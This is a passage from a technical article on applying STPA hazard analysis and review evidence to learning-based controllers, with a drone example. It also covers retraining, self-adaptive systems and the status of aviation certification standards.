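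The first class is the hardest to fill in for an RL controller. Thomas's quickest method is to ask specialists why the controller would make that decision. This took under 15 minutes on one real project, but nobody can answer the question that quickly for a neural network. A reviewer should expect test results and training history here, and should be suspicious of an entry whose only explanation is that the policy "lacked sufficient training".

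### Evidence that can replace a proof

A reviewer can first check traceability by following each loss through a hazard, a UCA, a scenario and a requirement to a test result. In one chain for the drone, the loss is a destroyed drone, the hazard is flying within 0.25 metres of an obstacle, the UCA is a weak turn in a crosswind, the scenario is a simulator without wind, the requirement is to train in wind, and the test is run in wind. If that test records successful deliveries but not the drone's distance from obstacles, the chain is broken. Tracing from the tests back to the losses will also reveal tests that no longer match any scenario.

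SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), or J3307, sets objectives, activities and required documents for each sub-step, according to Vernacchia's *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025). Reviewers therefore know what to ask for, and a customer or regulator can write the standard into a contract and check the analysis against it.

Thomas and Young (2026), in *Quality Control for Real-World STPA*, audited a government-funded STPA of an information system that had run for several years without producing the expected results. They scored 70 items from 0 ("not addressed") to 3 ("fully addressed"). Fifty-seven items scored 0, ten scored 1, one scored 2, none scored 3, and two did not apply. The engineers were talented and used STPA's vocabulary, but they had skipped most of the required activities. The auditors blamed the lack of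 an experienced facilitator, formal training and a plan for reviews.

The audit covers a single project, which began before the standard existed, so the team may have lost some points for documents that nobody had requested. Both auditors are STPA specialists, and their remedies include more STPA training and certification. The scores are still a good reason not to accept an analysis just because it uses the right terms. Even a high score would show only that a team did the work, not that its findings are right.

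The reviewer also needs evidence that further work would find little. A second pass by the same people with the same diagram provides almost none, so a different analyst should start from a blank page. The reviewer can then estimate the total number of findings in the way biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake, by seeing how many of the second catch were also in the first:

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m}$$

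Suppose the first analyst derives 40 safety constraints, the second derives 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 40 × 30 / 24 = 50. Together the analysts found 46, so about four are missing. The formula assumes that the analysts worked independently and that every constraint was equally easy to find. In practice both will find the obvious constraints and miss the obscure ones, which makes the estimate too low. A low estimate of missing constraints is therefore a weaker reason to stop than a high one is to continue. A sensible rule is to stop when a fresh analyst finds no new constraint for any serious loss.

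Finally, the tests should create the conditions in the scenarios. A thousand random flights provide no evidence about flying with a blinded scanner if the scanner worked on all of them. But Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, argue that testing alone is insufficient where a system must fail less than once in a billion demands. Engineers normally supplement testing with a detailed understanding of the design, which Bloomfield and Rushby consider infeasible for machine learning. They would instead surround the learned part with simpler, conventionally engineered guards.

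The reviewer should therefore ask how much of the safety argument depends on the policy behaving well. Modest evidence about the policy may be enough if a verified filter prevents the hazard whatever the policy does, but not if the policy alone keeps the drone away from people. If the filter itself needs machine learning, for example to recognise other cars, the reviewer has the same difficulty judging the evidence for the filter. Bloomfield and Rushby also call for new hazard analysis methods suited to AI, so at least one person who helped write the 2018 NASA report still regards the problem as open.

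### Three questions for a reviewer

Each question in this checklist addresses one of the obstacles from 2018. The answers are invented and concern a drone with a remote pilot.

| Obstacle | Question | Poor answer | Good answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | What lies between the policy and the motors, and what could disable several of those parts at once? | "The flight computer has built-in safety functions." | "Commands pass through a filter and a selector. Both shared a power supply with the laser scanner, so we gave the selector its own battery. If the filter goes silent, the selector lands the drone." |
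| Authority | When two controllers disagree, which one prevails, and how does each of them find out? | "The pilot is always in charge." | "The pilot's cut-off overrides the policy. The display shows which controller the selector is obeying, not which one the pilot requested. If the radio link fails for two seconds, the drone lands by itself." |
| Dependence on the analyst | What did a second analyst find that the first did not? | "Our experts reviewed the analysis and agreed with it." | "She drew her own diagram and found six new constraints. One concerned people on the landing spot, so we added a camera check. A third analyst found nothing new for any loss involving injury." |

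The good answers are specific enough for the reviewer to check. She can disconnect the filter on the ground and see whether the selector responds, or ask for the second analyst's diagram.

A poor answer need not lead to outright rejection. If nobody has repeated the analysis, the reviewer could allow flights over an empty, fenced field while a second analyst repeats it, because a missed hazard there would probably lead only to the loss of a drone. A poor answer about authority is more serious because the pilot's ability to intervene is often the reason for allowing early flights.

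### What retraining changes

An approved analysis describes a system with a particular policy. Retraining can replace that policy without changing any connection in the control structure, and the new policy may respond differently to the same inputs.

Suppose the drone's old policy moved 0.6 metres sideways to get round a tree and passed 0.1 metres from the trunk. The team adds a penalty for close passes and retrains the policy in gusts, with one tree at a time. A wide swerve now protects the drone from gusts and has little downside, so the new policy moves 1.4 metres. In the forest, a second trunk stands 1.5 metres to that side of the original path. The old policy cleared it by 0.9 metres, but the new one clears it by 0.1 metres and breaches the minimum separation.

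| Part of the analysis | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Losses and hazards | They stand, because the drone does the same job and must still keep 0.25 metres from obstacles |
| Control structure | The flight part stands, because the sensors, motor commands and safeguards are the same. The training part needs the new reward and wind scenarios |
| UCAs | The old wording stands, but the team no longer knows which UCAs the policy commits. It must add "the policy swerves more than 1.25 metres while a second trunk stands 1.5 metres to that side" |
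| Loss scenarios | They need new evidence. The new scenario is that training with single trees made wide swerves almost free |

Of Thomas's four classes, unsafe controller behaviour is the main one to revisit after retraining. Retraining doesn't change the likelihood of a hardware fault such as a loose connector, but the team should also retest the other classes because the policy may now respond differently to a fault. For example, the old policy might have slowed down when the scanner stopped sending data, while the new one keeps flying at the same speed.

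Engineers can find many of the changes by running both policies from the same starting points in the same gusts and inspecting every run in which the two paths differ by more than, say, 0.3 metres. They should include runs that look like improvements, since the wide swerve would have looked like one in a test with a single tree. This comparison helps locate changes, but the new policy still needs enough runs to estimate its failure rate.

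The links between findings reduce the work if the team also labels each piece of evidence with the version of the policy that produced it. After retraining, the team can search for the old version number to find everything that needs retesting.

Some updates affect more than the policy's behaviour. If the team gives the new policy a wind sensor, the control structure needs another feedback path, and the analyst must ask what happens if that sensor gives wrong readings. Even if the control structure diagram stays the same, a faster drone may leave the remote pilot too little time to intervene. At 10 metres per second instead of 5, it reaches a person 40 metres away in four seconds instead of eight.

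### Controllers that keep adapting in service

A team can test a retrained policy before releasing it, but a controller that learns during operation may change between flights or during one. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extends STPA to systems that change their own behaviour or structure while running.

Their reference model separates the managed system, which does the job, from the managing system, which changes the managed system. In their water heater, the managed system controls the temperature, and the managing system changes how it responds to temperature errors. The managing system contains four controllers. A Monitor collects data through probes, an Analyzer evaluates possible changes, a Planner selects one, and an Executor applies it through effectors. The four controllers share a store called Knowledge,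 which serves as their process model. In one UCA, the Monitor records a change in water flow late, so the Analyzer works with old data. The managing system may then choose settings for the wrong conditions and cause the water to overheat.

The analyst classifies each adaptation by its effect on safety, and the type determines what the analysis must consider:

| Type | What the managing system does | What the analyst must consider |
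|---|---|---|
| 0 | Changes nothing that affects a safety function | A probe or effector that interferes anyway, for instance by using processor time that a controller needs |
| I | Picks from options that engineers have shown to be safe in all conditions | An option from outside the safe set, or corrupted data about which options are in it |
| II | Picks from a fixed set of options, each safe only under certain conditions | Late, missing or wrong data about the conditions, so that it applies an option at the wrong time |
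| III | Uses options that engineers could not define or show to be safe in advance | The Type II problems, a late or missing switch to a fail-safe configuration, and outdated or conflicting goals |

Diemert and Weber applied the method to three systems:

| System | Type | Hazards | UCAs | Loss scenarios | Mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water heater | II | 1 | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Delta IoT, a wireless network of building sensors | III | 2 | 29 | 33 | 48 |
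| UNDERSEA, an underwater vehicle | III | 3 | 45 | 60 | 50 |

One Delta IoT scenario begins with radio interference, which stops some sensors from transmitting. The adaptation goals conflict, so the Planner can't find a configuration that meets them all, and it produces no plan. The network's configuration doesn't change, and security staff receive no report of an incident. An analyst who studied only the sensors and radios could easily have missed the conflicting goals.

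The results show that analysts can apply the method to different kinds of system, but not that it finds more than ordinary STPA, because Diemert and Weber did not compare the two. They also did not have other analysts repeat the work. They wrote only one or two scenarios for each UCA because there were too many possible combinations, so the totals don't show how complete the analysis is. The method assumes the Monitor-Analyzer-Planner-Executor design, and engineers carry it out before deployment, not while the system is adapting.

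None of the three systems is an RL agent, but the types are useful for one. A drone policy that updates its network weights in flight is Type III, since nobody can list the possible weights in advance. Its learning algorithm acts as a Planner, and a basic design may have no Analyzer to check each update before the drone flies with it. The analyst should treat the lack of an Analyzer as a missing controller.

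Designers can avoid much of the problem by turning Type III into Type II. They could train and test one policy for calm air and another for wind, freeze both, and let the drone switch between them. The important UCA is then "the Executor installs the calm-air policy while the wind exceeds that policy's limit", which engineers can test. The drone can no longer adapt to conditions that nobody foresaw, but the change is usually worthwhile for a safety-critical controller.

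### Too many states to list

Harel (2026), in *STPD*, argues that systems like these expose a basic limit of STPA. Engineers can't identify every UCA in advance because the number of possible states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Components that learn add to the problem because their behaviour keeps changing.

Harel's alternative, system-theoretic process design (STPD), starts from correct operation. Engineers define a limited number of operating scenarios, and the components share a record of which one is active. The system permits only commands that fit the active scenario, and enters a safe mode when it can't identify that scenario with confidence. Harel's main example is an incident near Kandahar in 2001. Somebody changed a GPS unit's battery during a strike, which reset the unit and replaced the target's coordinates with the unit's own. Under STPD, the system would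 have detected that the unit's mode did not fit an attack.

STPA does not require a list of states, although the arithmetic is right. Thirty yes-or-no variables have 2³⁰ combinations, about 1.07 billion. If only two of the variables determine whether a command is unsafe, a single UCA that specifies values for those two covers 2²⁸, or about 268 million, of the combinations. *STPA Step 4 Building Formal Scenarios* (Thomas, 2024) applies the same principle to causes. The analyst writes a few broad scenarios, looks for a solution to each, and adds detail only where no solution works. In the Kandahar case, the broad scenario is that the operator sends coordinates while the GPS unit shows its own position. A requirement that the unit display whose position it is showing would cover the reset whether a battery change or something else caused it.

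Abstraction works best when the solution applies just as broadly. A filter that keeps the drone 0.25 metres from every obstacle covers millions of states at once. If the solution is to train the policy to keep its distance, testers have to check whether it does so across all those states, and they can only sample them. Harel's objection therefore has some force against analyses that rely on the policy itself.

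STPD has the same difficulty, because engineers still have to think of the scenarios and the rules for moving between them. Harel accepts that success depends on how well these are defined, and that the proposal still needs to be formalised and empirically validated. A safe mode is also harder to define for an aircraft than for a machine that can stop. STPD's most useful idea for STPA is the shared record of the active scenario, which would help a pilot and a learning copilot notice that they are following different plans.

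### What the rules accept

Several industry standards include STPA. MIT's *STPA in Industry Standards and Processes* (2024) lists ISO/PAS 21448, which covers cars that can be unsafe without any fault, and DO-356A, which covers aircraft cybersecurity. For engineers in any industry, J3307 defines what an STPA must contain, and SAE International's J3187, *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), recommends how to do one.

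Civil aircraft certification has moved more slowly. A draft called AIR6913 would explain how to use STPA alongside the standard processes for aircraft development and safety assessment. In March 2025, Thomas reported in *A New STPA Standard for Aircraft Safety Assessment and Development Assurance* that the draft had failed its committee ballot. Of the 80 members who voted, 48 (60 per cent) approved it, short of the 75 per cent required. All 32 opponents had proposed wording they would accept, so the dispute was at least partly about the text.

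Regulators' specialists have been more favourable. *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a project sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with participants from the European regulator EASA, Brazil's ANAC, the UN's aviation agency ICAO and NASA. The participants applied STPA to real aircraft systems, then compared their findings with problems that had emerged in service, which the organisers had withheld from them. They found flaws that professional teams using standard methods had missed, and recommended adding STPA to safety assessments.

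The evaluation is better evidence than most comparisons of STPA with older methods because the known problems were withheld. But one of STPA's developers co-wrote it, and many of its conclusions come from surveys of the participants. The evaluation is also not FAA policy. The FAA had no guidance for a company submitting an STPA, no sufficiently specific criteria for judging one, and too few staff with experience of the method. The participants also noticed that a company that finds new dangers with an unfamiliar method has little reason to show them to a regulator who would not otherwise have asked.

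The main aviation standard for machine learning is still unfinished. SAE International and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025. Committee slides from SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) that month gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026.

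An applicant can't assume that ED-324 will cover an RL controller. The same committee's taxonomy, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), has a scenario builder for AI technologies, "in particular supervised learning", in which a program learns from examples with known answers. That emphasis doesn't settle ED-324's scope, but the kind of evidence used for supervised learning would transfer poorly to RL. Assessors can check a labelled set of runway images for errors and gaps, but an RL agent has no equivalent set because nobody has labelled the right action for each moment. Whether the standard covers learning in service is a separate question, because the approval would be based on tests of a fixed policy that the controller would no longer be using after its first update.
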